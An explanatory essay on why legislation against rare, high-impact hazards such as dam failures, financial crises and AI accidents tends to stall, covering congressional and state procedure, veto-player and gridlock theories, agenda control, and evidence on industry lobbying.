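# Why laws against rare catastrophes stall in legislatures, and what this means for AI safety bills

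## How a bill becomes law and where it can be stopped

Legislatures regularly consider bills meant to prevent disasters that are unlikely in any given year but do great damage when they happen: a blowout at an offshore oil well, an explosion at a chemical plant, the collapse of several large banks at once, and lately an accident or attack involving an advanced AI system. Many of these bills fail, are reintroduced in the next legislature and fail again. There are four main explanations. The rules of lawmaking may give opponents too many chances to stop a bill. The companies that would pay for the precautions may lobby harder than the people who would benefit. Voters may not reward politicians for a disaster that never happened. Or the bills may be badly designed and deserve to fail. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a bill becomes law, because each involves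 a different part of the process.

Most bills that fail never come to a vote. Suppose a member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill in March requiring the owners of large dams to inspect them every year and repair any defects they find. The Speaker sends it to a committee that already has several hundred bills, and the committee's chair schedules no hearing. No member ever votes against the bill, and perhaps very few would have. Twenty-two months later, that Congress ends and the bill lapses.

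Dam failure is a rare high-impact risk, meaning one that is unlikely in any one year but would do very large damage. *Legislating for the Future*, by the law professors Gould and Van Loo, contrasts such risks with frequent harms such as car accidents and water pollution. The example it studies is the financial crisis, which it groups with other rare high-impact risks such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and catastrophes caused by new technology.

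In political science, a veto point is a stage in lawmaking where opponents can stop a bill. The committee was a veto point for the dam bill. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. The Constitution makes the House, the Senate and (short of an override) the President veto players. A committee chair is less clearly a veto player, because the chair's power comes from rules that the chamber wrote and could change, but in most cases the practical effect is the same. When a bill stops at any veto point, the status quo, meaning the existing law, continues. For a new hazard, that may mean no rule at all.

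### The route through Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and notes that many bills skip or repeat some of them. After a bill is introduced, it is referred, or assigned, to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. In the House, the Speaker refers bills on the advice of the nonpartisan parliamentarian, who considers each committee's jurisdiction (the subjects on which it may act) and past decisions. A bill that touches several subjects can go to several committees, each of which works on its own portion. The Senate almost always refers a bill to the one committee that covers its main subject. Referral does not stop a bill, but it determines which committees can stall it by not acting.

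The chair of the committee then decides which bills get attention. Every committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, so a chair who dislikes one can take no action on it. The rules do not require a hearing, but a bill the chair favours may get one, where agencies, companies and interest groups testify for and against it. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and then decide by majority vote whether to report it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so open defeats in committee are unusual.

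A bill reported by a committee goes onto a calendar, and many bills never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They bring up most of these under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. For other bills, they ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, for a resolution setting the terms of debate. The House votes first on the resolution and then on the bill, each by simple majority. Leaders can block a bill by not scheduling it. Gould and Van Loo observe that leaders often avoid subjects that split their own members, so a bill with majority support in the House as a whole can still wait indefinitely.

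Individual members have far more power in the Senate than in the House. The Senate can take up a bill quickly by unanimous consent, which means that a senator, usually the majority leader, asks to proceed to the bill and nobody objects. Any senator can object, and can warn the leader by placing a hold on the bill, which often keeps the leader from asking. Without consent, the leader must make a motion to proceed, and senators can debate that motion, the bill itself and most amendments without limit.

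The remedy for endless debate is cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the vote follows two session days later, and if three-fifths of the Senate agree (normally 60 of 100), no more than 30 further hours of consideration remain before a final vote by simple majority. The three-fifths is a share of all sitting senators and not of those voting, so an absent senator helps the opponents as much as a hostile one. A contested bill may need cloture once on the motion to proceed and again on the bill, and leaders short of floor time may decide against spending those days even where they have the 60 votes. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis of 2008, passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39, and Gould and Van Loo point out that a single changed vote would have doomed it. (How models of legislative gridlock treat the 60-vote requirement belongs to the case against the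 rules.)

Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. If it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. Each chamber must accept or reject that compromise without changes, and senators can again debate it at length. Either chamber can also stop the other's bill by never taking it up.

The President acts last and has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the President does neither, the bill ordinarily becomes law without a signature, though it can fail if Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Vetoes are easy to notice but account for very few failures. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) list thirteen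 vetoes and no overrides for 2023 and 2024. All nine vetoes in 2023 were of resolutions disapproving an action by a federal agency or the District of Columbia's council. The threat of a veto matters more than these numbers suggest, because Congress usually adjusts a bill to the President's position before sending it.

A bill therefore has to get through every stage, and opponents can stop it at any one of them, in most cases without casting a vote. In a 1980 passage that Gould and Van Loo quote, the political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote that "it may seem astonishing" that Congress ever passes regulation whose costs fall on a few well-organised firms. One reason he gave was that these firms can register their opposition at many points.

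### State legislatures

State bills follow broadly the same path, through committees, two chambers (one in Nebraska) and a governor. California and New York, where legislators have been especially active on advanced AI, each add a practice of their own.

In California, the appropriations committee of each chamber moves bills that would cost the state more than a set amount onto its "suspense file". The committee decides on all the bills in the file at a single hearing, usually once in the spring and once in late summer. It can go through hundreds of bills in an afternoon without hearing testimony, as the chair reads out results that were largely settled beforehand. A bill that the committee "holds" goes no further that year, and nobody has to give a reason. The official reason is cost, but the committee can just as easily use the procedure to stop a relatively inexpensive bill with powerful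 opponents, provided its estimated cost is over the threshold.

In New York, a bill's contents can change after the legislature passes it. The legislature passes many bills in the last weeks of its regular session, around June, and the governor acts on them over the rest of the year. During those months, the governor can use the prospect of a veto to bargain for changes. If legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the changes early the next year in a separate bill called a chapter amendment. The rules companies must follow can therefore differ from those the legislature first passed, and can be noticeably weaker.

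Governors in both states can also veto a bill outright. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, and legislators seldom attempt one, even when the governor's party holds that many seats.

### The two-year limit and the share of bills that pass

A federal bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, whatever stage it has reached. Supporters who want to try again must reintroduce it and start from referral. When the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) ended, 785 measures were on the two chambers' calendars, according to the Congressional Record. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027 and had 563 measures waiting at the end of August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

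*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Democrats will take over both chambers in January. The article comes from an automated newsroom, so it is a weak source, but if it is right, new committee chairs will choose which of the lapsed bills get a hearing.

The deadline also pushes lawmaking towards the end of each Congress. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) counted 106 laws from the 118th Congress by late October 2024. The final total was 274, so about three-fifths came in the last weeks, many of them during the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

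The National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers* gives that total. Over the same two years, members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (a joint resolution can also become law), so about 1.7% became law. The Congressional Record's figures for bills alone show roughly where the rest stopped.

| 118th Congress | House bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Members introduced | 10,556 | 5,646 |
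| A committee of the same chamber reported | 831 | 547 |
| The same chamber passed | 660 | 275 |
| The other chamber passed | 178 | 95 |

A chamber can pass a bill that no committee reported, so each row is not quite a subset of the one above. Even so, committees clearly stop the most bills, since they reported only about 8% of House bills. Roughly a quarter of the House bills that passed the House also passed the Senate.

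The 118th was an unproductive Congress. The three before it enacted 362, 344 and 442 laws, but even 442 is under 3% of the number of bills and joint resolutions introduced in the 118th. Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017) puts the House's ratio of bills passed to bills introduced at 8% in 2011–2012 and 14% in 2015–2016. The ratio was about 6% in the 118th.

These percentages are a poor guide to a serious proposal's chances, overstating them in some ways and understating them in others. Many laws are symbolic. The 34 laws of 2023 include two that named veterans' clinics, in Michigan and New Mexico, and one that ordered commemorative coins for the Marine Corps. Without such laws, the rate for bills that would regulate anybody falls below 1.7%.

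On the other side, the denominator is padded. Members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and at most one copy can become law. Some bills are there to register a position, and their sponsors do not expect them to pass. A proposal can also become law inside another bill, in which case its own bill number counts as a failure. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) describes a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages that carried provisions on health care, American investment in China and a football stadium in Washington. Congress dropped that version. The stadium measure then passed by itself and appears in the National Archives' *118th Congress* as the last of the 274 laws; had the larger bill gone through, the same policy would have added nothing to the count. Roll Call notes that laws per Congress fell from an average of around 828 in the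 1950s to 355 over the last five full Congresses, while the laws themselves grew longer. Part of the decline, then, is a change in packaging. (Riding on a bill that leaders expect to enact has been one of the better routes for disaster-prevention measures, as some of the successful cases show.)

### The arithmetic of survival

A bill can be likely to fail overall even if it is likely to pass each stage and nobody is especially hostile to it. Suppose it must pass five stages, with a 70% chance at each. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance is almost the same if it needs approval from eight committees and has an 80% chance at each.

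Multiplying the odds at each stage relies heavily on the assumption that the stages are independent. In May 2023 the House referred H.R. 3746, a bill to raise the federal debt ceiling, to fourteen committees. If it had an independent 80% chance in each, its chance of getting through all of them would have been about 4%. The Congressional Record shows that the bill was introduced on 29 May, passed the House on 31 May and the Senate the next day, and was signed by the President on 3 June. No committee reported it. The President and the Speaker had already made a deal under the threat of a national default, and that deal got the bill through every stage. Multiplying the odds suits bills that leaders regard as optional, which probably include most bills against rare disasters until a disaster happens.

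Reintroducing a bill improves its odds of eventually passing. If a bill has a 17% chance in each Congress, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%. Over ten Congresses, or twenty years, the chance rises to 84%, so about one such bill in six would still fail every time through bad luck alone.

So a long run of failures is evidence that the attempts share an obstacle. Suppose half of all such bills are permanently blocked, while the other half have the 17% chance of passing on each attempt. After five failures, the probability that a given bill is blocked rises from 50% to just over 70%. After ten, it is about 86%.

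The conclusion depends on the starting figure. A bill with only the average 1.7% chance would have about a 15% chance of passing in ten attempts, so twenty years of failure would be the expected result. Luck still would not explain the failure, because odds that stay so low for twenty years need an explanation themselves. The arithmetic cannot identify the cause, since a hostile committee, a determined industry, an indifferent public and a defect that the sponsors never fix would all produce the same string of failures.

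## The case that legislative rules block these bills

People who blame the rules point out that most members of a legislature can want a law and still fail to pass it. The bill may need far more than a majority, or the few people who control the schedule may never allow a vote. If this explanation is right, a bill against a rare disaster can fail for twenty years even though most legislators favour it and nothing is wrong with its text.

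### Veto points and veto players

Immergut (1990), in *Political Arenas*, compares France, Switzerland and Sweden, where doctors with private patients all opposed government limits on private practice. National health insurance was defeated altogether in Switzerland, while most Swedish doctors ended up as salaried employees of the state. Swiss voters could reject a law in a referendum, whereas in Sweden a stable parliamentary majority usually supported the government. Immergut therefore concludes that "we have veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". Better organisation does not explain the difference, because well over 90% of doctors in both countries belonged to a single association. Strikes do not explain it either, since by Immergut's account they have never won doctors a political victory.

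On this account, an industry's power depends partly on which legislature it lobbies. A chemical company might be almost unbeatable in a legislature with a dozen places to stop a bill and fairly weak in one with two. The two explanations, legislative rules and industry opposition, therefore overlap, because a veto point blocks a bill only if someone uses it.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change the law. The theory's central concept is the winset of the status quo, which is the set of policies that all veto players prefer to the existing law. The law cannot change if the winset is empty, and it can change only a little if the winset is small. The winset tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

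Counting veto players can mislead, however, because a veto player whose views lie between those of the others adds no new obstacle. Any change the others accept will suit that player too. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule. Eight committees that want roughly the same thing are therefore closer to one obstacle than to eight, which is another reason to distrust multiplying the odds across stages.

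Tsebelis also compared laws on working time and working conditions across parliamentary democracies, and found that countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often. Countries with many veto players passed more laws in total, most of them minor. The theory does not imply that stability is good or bad, since people who like the existing law will be glad that it is hard to change.

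### The gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress. In his theory, a bill's fate usually depends on the vote needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, set out the order of moves. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. Senators then decide whether to allow a vote, the President signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress may try to override a veto.

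Suppose 100 senators each hold a different position on how strict the law on some hazard should be, from 1 (almost no rule) to 100 (very strict), and each votes for whichever option is closer to that position. The President's position is 20. The House has the same spread of opinion as the Senate, so by the absorption rule it adds no obstacle of its own.

Making the law stricter takes 60 votes for cloture. The sixtieth senator, counting down from the strictest, is senator 41, who is the cloture pivot because the motion fails without that vote. A President at 20 will also veto most stricter laws, and an override takes 67 votes. The sixty-seventh senator from the top is senator 34, the override pivot. For a laxer law, the count starts from the laxest senator. The President would sign the bill, so it needs only cloture, and the pivot is senator 60.

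The gridlock interval is the range of existing laws that no coalition can change, and here it runs from 34 to 60. Suppose the law stands at 40. Sixty senators want it stricter, enough to end debate, but the President vetoes their bill and they are seven votes short of an override. Only 39 senators want the law looser, too few to pass a bill.

Now suppose the law stands at 10. The median senator, at about 50, proposes a law at 50. The President, at 20, vetoes it because the old law is closer to the President's position. But senator 34 is 24 points from the old law and only 16 from the new one, so that senator and everyone stricter vote to override. The override gets about 70 votes. Senator 34 would accept anything up to 58, so the winset runs from 10 to 58.

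| Existing law | What could replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Anything up to 58 | Moves to 50 |
| 26 | Anything up to 42 | Moves to 42 |
| 40 | Nothing | Stays at 40 |
| 65 | Anything down to 55 | Moves to 55 |

The law at 26 is weaker than most senators would like, but Congress can strengthen it only as far as senator 34 will accept. Magazinnik cites family leave as a real example of gridlock. The existing law lay between the median legislator and the override pivot, so the President would veto any change the median legislator wanted, and Congress could not override the veto.

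In the example, the filibuster does not affect the chances of a stricter law. If the Senate abolished it, the lower end of the interval would stay at 34, because overriding a veto is harder than getting the 60 votes to end a filibuster. The filibuster starts to matter when the President favours regulation. With a President at 60, the interval would run from 41 to 60, and abolishing the filibuster would let Congress change laws between 41 and 50. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of archived student notes that comes with a warning about its accuracy, uses such shifts to explain why new presidents often have a short productive period. The election moves the interval, and Congress changes the laws that now fall outside it until it has none left to change.

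The example also shows how a law can become outdated when no one is able to fix it. Gould and Van Loo describe "policy drift", in which a statute stays the same while circumstances change. Banks, for instance, moved business into forms that the banking laws did not cover. Suppose a law starts at 50 and new technology reduces its effective strictness by one point each year. With the President at 20, the law would be stuck for sixteen years, until it fell to 34, and the first changes after that would be small.

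Evidence for the theory is mixed. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) predicts gridlock both when one party controls the Presidency and Congress and when control is divided, which fits complaints of gridlock under both arrangements. A more demanding prediction is that Congress passes fewer major laws when the interval is wider. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) observed that this prediction still lacked strong support, although *Pivotal Politics* had been influential for almost two decades. The article found the predicted pattern after separating landmark laws that raised ideological disputes from those that did not. This distinction matters for disaster prevention because an inspection rule for dams may divide members by region or industry far more than by ideology.

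The position of the existing law is a larger problem for the model. A new hazard may have almost no rules covering it, which in the example puts the existing law near 10 or lower. If most members want a rule in that case, the simple model predicts that they will get one. The model is therefore better at explaining why Congress cannot tighten a moderate law on a familiar hazard than why it leaves a new hazard alone.

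The prediction depends on members wanting a rule. If 60 of the 100 senators sat between 1 and 15, a law at 10 would barely move, but then the bill would fail for lack of support and the rules would matter little. The model can explain how rules stop a popular bill on an unregulated hazard only if something is added to it, usually control over what comes to a vote or a second issue that divides the bill's supporters.

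### Control over what comes to a vote

Suppose the law is at 10 and the chair of the responsible committee, who is at 5, never schedules the bill. The seventy senators who would have voted to override a veto then never get to vote on it.

The chair might refuse to report a bill even when the chair would welcome some new rule. If the existing law were at 1, the chair would prefer a modest rule at 5. But once the committee reports a bill, the full chamber can amend it to 50, which the chair would like much less than 1, so the chair's best choice is to report nothing. This power matters most for new hazards. Tsebelis notes that whoever makes the proposals has the most influence when the winset (the set of alternatives that would defeat the existing law) is large, and it is largest when the existing law is extreme.

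A majority could in principle bypass the chair. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, though signing means defying the chair and usually their own party's leaders. Any theory of agenda control therefore has to explain why majorities accept the chair's control.

Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that the majority party acts as a cartel. In a summary by Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012), majority party members give committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee special powers over the agenda. Members accept that some bills they like will never reach the floor because the same system keeps off bills that most of the party dislikes. Cox and McCubbins date the arrangement in the House to rules adopted in 1890.

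In the example, suppose members 1 to 55 form the majority party, so that its middle member is at 28. Moving the law from 10 to 50 would take it from 18 points away from that member to 22 points away, so the party would use this power to block the bill. If the existing law were at 1, 50 would be closer to that member, and the bill would go ahead. The party blocks stricter bills only when the existing law lies between 6 and 50. If members 46 to 100 held the majority instead, their middle member would be at 73 and would prefer a law at 50 to any weaker one.

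A party cartel can explain why a safety bill fails while the party less keen on regulation is in charge, but it does not easily explain why a bill fails for twenty years while control passes back and forth. The longer failure may occur because party leaders are reluctant to raise subjects that split their own members. Gould and Van Loo give the example of financial regulation. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to pursue it, but they disagree about it among themselves. Progressives generally want stricter rules, while moderates often resist them and have sometimes voted to loosen the rules. Early in the Biden administration, Democratic leaders concentrated on climate, infrastructure and social programmes, which largely united the party.

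It is hard to measure how much the cartel blocks, because bills that never reach the floor leave no floor votes to count. Cox and McCubbins relied partly on "rolls", votes in which a bill passes although most of the majority party opposed it. Rolls are very rare in the House, which Cox and McCubbins took as a sign of control. *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* calculates that chance alone would produce about the same rate, and argues that a party may sometimes arrange to be rolled for strategic reasons. This considerably weakens the statistical evidence, but chairs and leaders still have their formal powers. The dispute is about how consistently a party directs the use of those powers.

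### A second disputed issue

Krehbiel's model puts every senator on a single line from lax to strict. Real bills usually raise more than one question, and a bill can fail because of the second even if nearly everyone agrees on the first.

Federal bills often also raise the question of preemption, which is whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject. Suppose 85 of 100 senators want a federal safety rule. Thirty of them will support it only if it overrides state laws, because they want companies to face one set of requirements. Another thirty will support it only if it leaves state laws alone, because they fear a weak federal rule would replace stronger state ones. The remaining 25 would accept either version. Each version has 55 supporters, which is a majority but five votes short of cloture, so neither passes even though only 15 senators oppose a rule.

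Here the 60-vote requirement seriously hurts the chances of a bill on a hazard with no existing rule, a case the one-line model could not explain. A compromise might still save the bill. Senators could agree to override some state laws and not others, or one group could give way in return for help on an unrelated bill. Tsebelis leaves such trades out of the theory because, he argues, almost any outcome becomes possible once they are allowed. Party leaders also have to think the bill is worth the time and attention it takes to arrange a compromise.

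### Why rare hazards may fare worse

The obstacles described so far apply to other bills as well as those on rare disasters. The rules might be a greater obstacle to bills on many rare disasters because these hazards fall under several committees, no deadline forces a vote, and they can split a party, as financial regulation splits the Democrats.

Congress assigns bills to committees by subject, but a single hazard can span several subjects. A bill on laboratory-made pathogens could concern public health, farm animals, research funding, exports and border security. King argues in *Turf Wars* that a bill's fate depends on which committee has authority over it. That authority also changes over time. King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, distinguishes the subjects written into each chamber's rules from a "common law" of past referrals, the decisions about which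 committee receives a bill. Committees gain new subjects mainly through referrals, one ambiguous bill at a time, so they have reason to compete for a hazard that did not exist when the rules were written.

In 1974 the House allowed the Speaker to refer a bill to more than one committee, which according to the Congressional Research Service (2008) was often a way to avoid choosing between rival claims. This also scattered responsibility for a policy still further. In 1995 the House stopped referring bills to several committees as equals and required the Speaker to name a primary one. Committees' claims still overlap because the rules describe subjects in general terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* explains. Three committees can claim some part of foreign trade, for example. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee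 Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." The 9/11 Commission complained that homeland security was scattered among committees, and in 2026 the House divided a package of AI bills among several committees.

It is less clear that scattered authority kills bills. By the absorption rule, a second committee is an extra obstacle only if it is more hostile than the first. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* models legislators who want both a policy they like and a larger territory for their committee. In the model, they compromise on policy to win the bill, and these fights generally make the final policy more moderate. The paper tested the model on bills about internet intellectual property, which has little in common with disaster prevention, but the result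 suggests that competition between committees can change a bill without stopping it. Competition also shows that committees want to handle the subject. Bills on a hazard that is a minor part of six committees' work and the main concern of none may fare worse than bills the committees fight over.

The lack of a deadline is probably a more serious handicap. Tsebelis notes that the winset depends on the default outcome if nothing passes, which is usually the existing law. For the debt-ceiling bill of 2023, however, the default outcome was a national default. Almost every veto player preferred some compromise to that, so the winset was very large. For a bill on dam safety, the default outcome is another year under the present rules, and most years go by without a disaster.

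State budgets offer a rough test of how much divided government delays legislation. A researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* reports that it tends to slow legislation. Yet in states where the government shuts down if the budget is late, budgets are no later under divided control than under unified control. The same disagreements exist in these states, but the threat of a shutdown pushes legislators to settle them. This shows that the effect of veto players depends heavily on what happens when they fail to agree. However, every legislature must eventually pass a budget, so the comparison cannot show how a deadline would affect a bill that legislators are free to ignore.

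### The vote on Dodd-Frank

Gould and Van Loo call the filibuster perhaps the most important institutional obstacle to regulation. Their main example is the Senate's 60–39 vote for the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The bill was supported by 57 Democrats and allied independents, and by three Republicans from Democratic-leaning states. Although the worst financial crisis in decades had just happened and voters had given the Democrats an unusually large majority, the bill had no votes to spare. Gould and Van Loo conclude that in ordinary times the filibuster rules out most financial regulation, because a united minority party can stop a bill that the President, the House and most senators want.

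Only cloture required 60 votes, so the final tally is useful mainly as a measure of how large the supporting coalition was. The narrow margin is also less telling than it looks. Leaders who need 60 votes have every reason to make a bill as strict as the sixtieth senator will accept and no stricter. Had 65 senators been willing to support Dodd-Frank, its sponsors could have asked for more and might again have finished with about 60. A successful bill with no votes to spare is what the theory of pivots predicts, and the margin cannot show by itself how close the effort came to failure. (The theory also predicts bipartisan coalitions, which three Republicans only just provide.)

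The filibuster may therefore weaken more laws than it blocks. If the President is at 60 and the existing law is at 35 in the earlier example, the law moves to 50 without the filibuster but only to 47 with it, because 47 is the strictest law senator 41 will accept. A law passes in both cases, but the filibuster makes it three points less strict.

### The objection that every bill faces the same rules

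The bills that became law in 2023 and 2024 faced the same two chambers and the same President as the bills that failed. If the rules are the same for every bill, they cannot explain why some kinds of bill do worse than others.

One reply, found in Gould and Van Loo's work, is that the rules for spending and regulation differ somewhat. Congress can pass some spending and tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it generally cannot pass regulation this way. For some hazards, spending can partly substitute for regulation. Congress can pay for vaccine stockpiles or clean energy, for example. It cannot buy safer private banks in the same way, and most of the large sums it spends on financial crises go out after the crisis has begun. If this explanation is right, Congress should take more preventive action on hazards it can reduce by spending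 than on hazards that require it to constrain companies, and this can be tested.

A second reply is that the same rules can affect some bills more than others. The Senate's sixty-vote requirement severely hinders a bill that splits its natural supporters but barely affects one that unites both parties. This is true, but it applies to much more than disaster prevention. Bills on immigration or trade also cross committee lines, divide parties and lack deadlines, so the reply explains why Congress passes little contested regulation of any kind. Gould and Van Loo support it with a detailed case study of finance, but the case study does not compare how often bills on rare and frequent harms pass.

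Of the three features, only the missing deadline has much to do with rarity. A rare harm may produce no victims for decades, so legislators are embarrassed by doing nothing less often than when a harm keeps producing victims. But that is a difference in public attention, and the rules merely allow legislators to act on it.

Dodd-Frank's later history is also hard to explain by rules alone. A law in the middle of the gridlock interval should be as hard to weaken as to strengthen. Yet in 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the act's automatic stricter oversight of banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate still had the filibuster, but the bill passed both chambers by wide margins, with some Democrats joining the Republican majority, after a large lobbying campaign by midsized banks.

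## The case that affected industries block these bills

The midsized banks that lobbied for the 2018 changes to Dodd-Frank stood to save a lot of money, while most of the people exposed to the added risk had probably never heard of the bill. People who blame industry for the failure of disaster-prevention bills think this imbalance is typical, and that the companies that would pay for precautions fight harder than the people they would protect.

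### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The members of a large group may all want the same law, but each benefits whether or not they helped pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone.

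Suppose a safety rule would cost five chemical companies $100 million a year each and cut the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $1 billion a year, twice the cost, but only about $3 for each American. Now suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would cut the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That is worth $20 million a year to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone. A citizen who gave $3 to support the bill would make no noticeable difference, and would be just as safe without giving if it passed.

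Veto points add to the companies' advantage because opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of them. A bill that must pass five independent stages, with a 90% chance at each, has a 59% chance overall. If the industry concentrates its spending on one committee and cuts the chance there to 30%, the overall chance falls to about 20%. Even if supporters then made the other four stages certain, the overall chance would be only 30%, and to raise it further they would have to win back that committee.

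Industry opposition may matter more for bills on rare hazards, because nobody on the other side has yet suffered a loss. A bill on drunk driving also protects a large and scattered public, but drunk driving produces victims every week, and their families have founded effective campaign groups. The people who will die in a future dam failure cannot organize this way because they do not know who they are.

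Companies also know more than legislators about the hazards they create. Gould and Van Loo note that members of Congress are mostly generalists, that Congress has cut its own staff since 1980, and that some of the remaining staff are too young to remember the last financial crisis. Congress then turns to the regulated companies for expertise, and the companies have reasons to present the facts in their own favor. Legislators can check an industry's claims about a frequent harm against accident statistics, but when the harm is rare, its probability, the likely damage and the effect of the proposed rule are all open to dispute.

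Wilson found it surprising that Congress ever passes laws of this kind, but he also explained how it sometimes does. A "policy entrepreneur", such as a senator or a campaigner, uses a scandal or crisis to rouse people who would not have organised by themselves. Because the theory allows for some of these laws to pass, it is harder to refute. Testing it requires evidence about how often industries win.

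### What happened on 98 lobbying issues

Stories of powerful lobbies tend to come from cases where the lobby won, so they are a poor guide to how often lobbies win. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by drawing a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying disclosures, weighted towards the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on, however obscure. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years each, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

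After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. On 62 of the issues, lobbying began before the study's first two-year period and continued after it. People who lobby to change federal policy therefore usually fail repeatedly, whatever the subject.

Money was a surprisingly poor predictor of the results. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare the two sides, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. According to a synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain under 5% of the difference between success and failure.

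The main reason is that rich groups usually face other rich groups. When the refining industry opposed a rule to reduce sulphur in petrol, for example, it faced car manufacturers as well as environmentalists, and lost. Only 19 of the 98 issues involved a large imbalance of resources. The richer side was defending existing policy on seven of those and succeeded on six. It wanted change on the other twelve and got it on five, about the same rate as in the whole sample.

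Money did have some effect when Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side's resources with its opponents'. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 76% chance of success over two years if they were at the 20th percentile of relative resources, and 94% if they were at the 80th. The effect was weaker after four years. Money may therefore be more reliable for delaying a change than for preventing it permanently, but a two-year delay is enough to kill a bill in Congress.

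The President's position mattered far more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not seeking change, and a 29% chance if it was. An industry defending existing policy is therefore likely to lose when the administration wants change, even if it spends heavily.

These averages do not settle the question for bills on rare disasters, because Olson's argument implies a lopsided contest over such bills and most contests in the sample were fairly even. The closest match is the seven issues on which the defenders were much richer. They won six of the seven, which fits the theory. But if defenders with no advantage win about 59% of the time, as they did across the sample, they would win at least six out of seven by luck roughly one time in seven.

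Spending can also understate an industry's power. A review published by the Cato Institute points out that defenders of existing policy often do not need to mobilise, and an industry that expects a bill to die in committee has no reason to spend money on it. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy already reflects wealthy groups' past victories. Their point applies better to banking, where companies have been shaping the law for a century, than to a new hazard, which may have no rules simply because no one had considered it.

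Totals might also hide the influence of a few very powerful groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that these groups' positions affect which policies pass, even though the two sides' total spending cancels out. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that having allies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies made no difference to a side's success. Groups on the list opposed each other on 17 issues, which would conceal some of their influence but probably not all of it.

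### The finance laws of 2000 and 2018

Gould and Van Loo find stronger signs of industry influence in two laws that loosened financial regulation. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 deregulated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a loan. A provision later known as the "Enron loophole" deregulated energy derivatives, which Enron traded. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had received campaign contributions from Enron, and his wife sat on its board. Documents that came out after Enron collapsed showed that the company had lobbied him to keep the provision in the final bill.

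Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both failed in 2023, were among the main backers of the 2018 rollback of Dodd-Frank. Dozens of senators received contributions linked to the two banks while Congress was considering the bill. A banking trade group spent $125,000 on advertisements thanking one senator for his help.

The contributions, the meetings and Enron's requests are well documented, but their effect on the votes is inferred. Gould and Van Loo call it difficult to link the banks' efforts directly to the bill's passage and say only that the money "presumably smoothed" the way. They cite Igan and Mishra's finding that legislators were more likely to vote for deregulation when financial firms spent more on lobbying and had connections to them. But lobbyists prefer to work with legislators who already agree with them, so the same pattern could appear even if lobbying changed few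 votes. Gramm, for example, might have kept the energy provision without Enron's help.

The harm from the rollback is also uncertain, because nobody can say with confidence whether the old rules would have saved either of the banks that failed. Gould and Van Loo attribute the failures partly to weak oversight and low capital, while federal investigators blamed Signature's failure on poor management.

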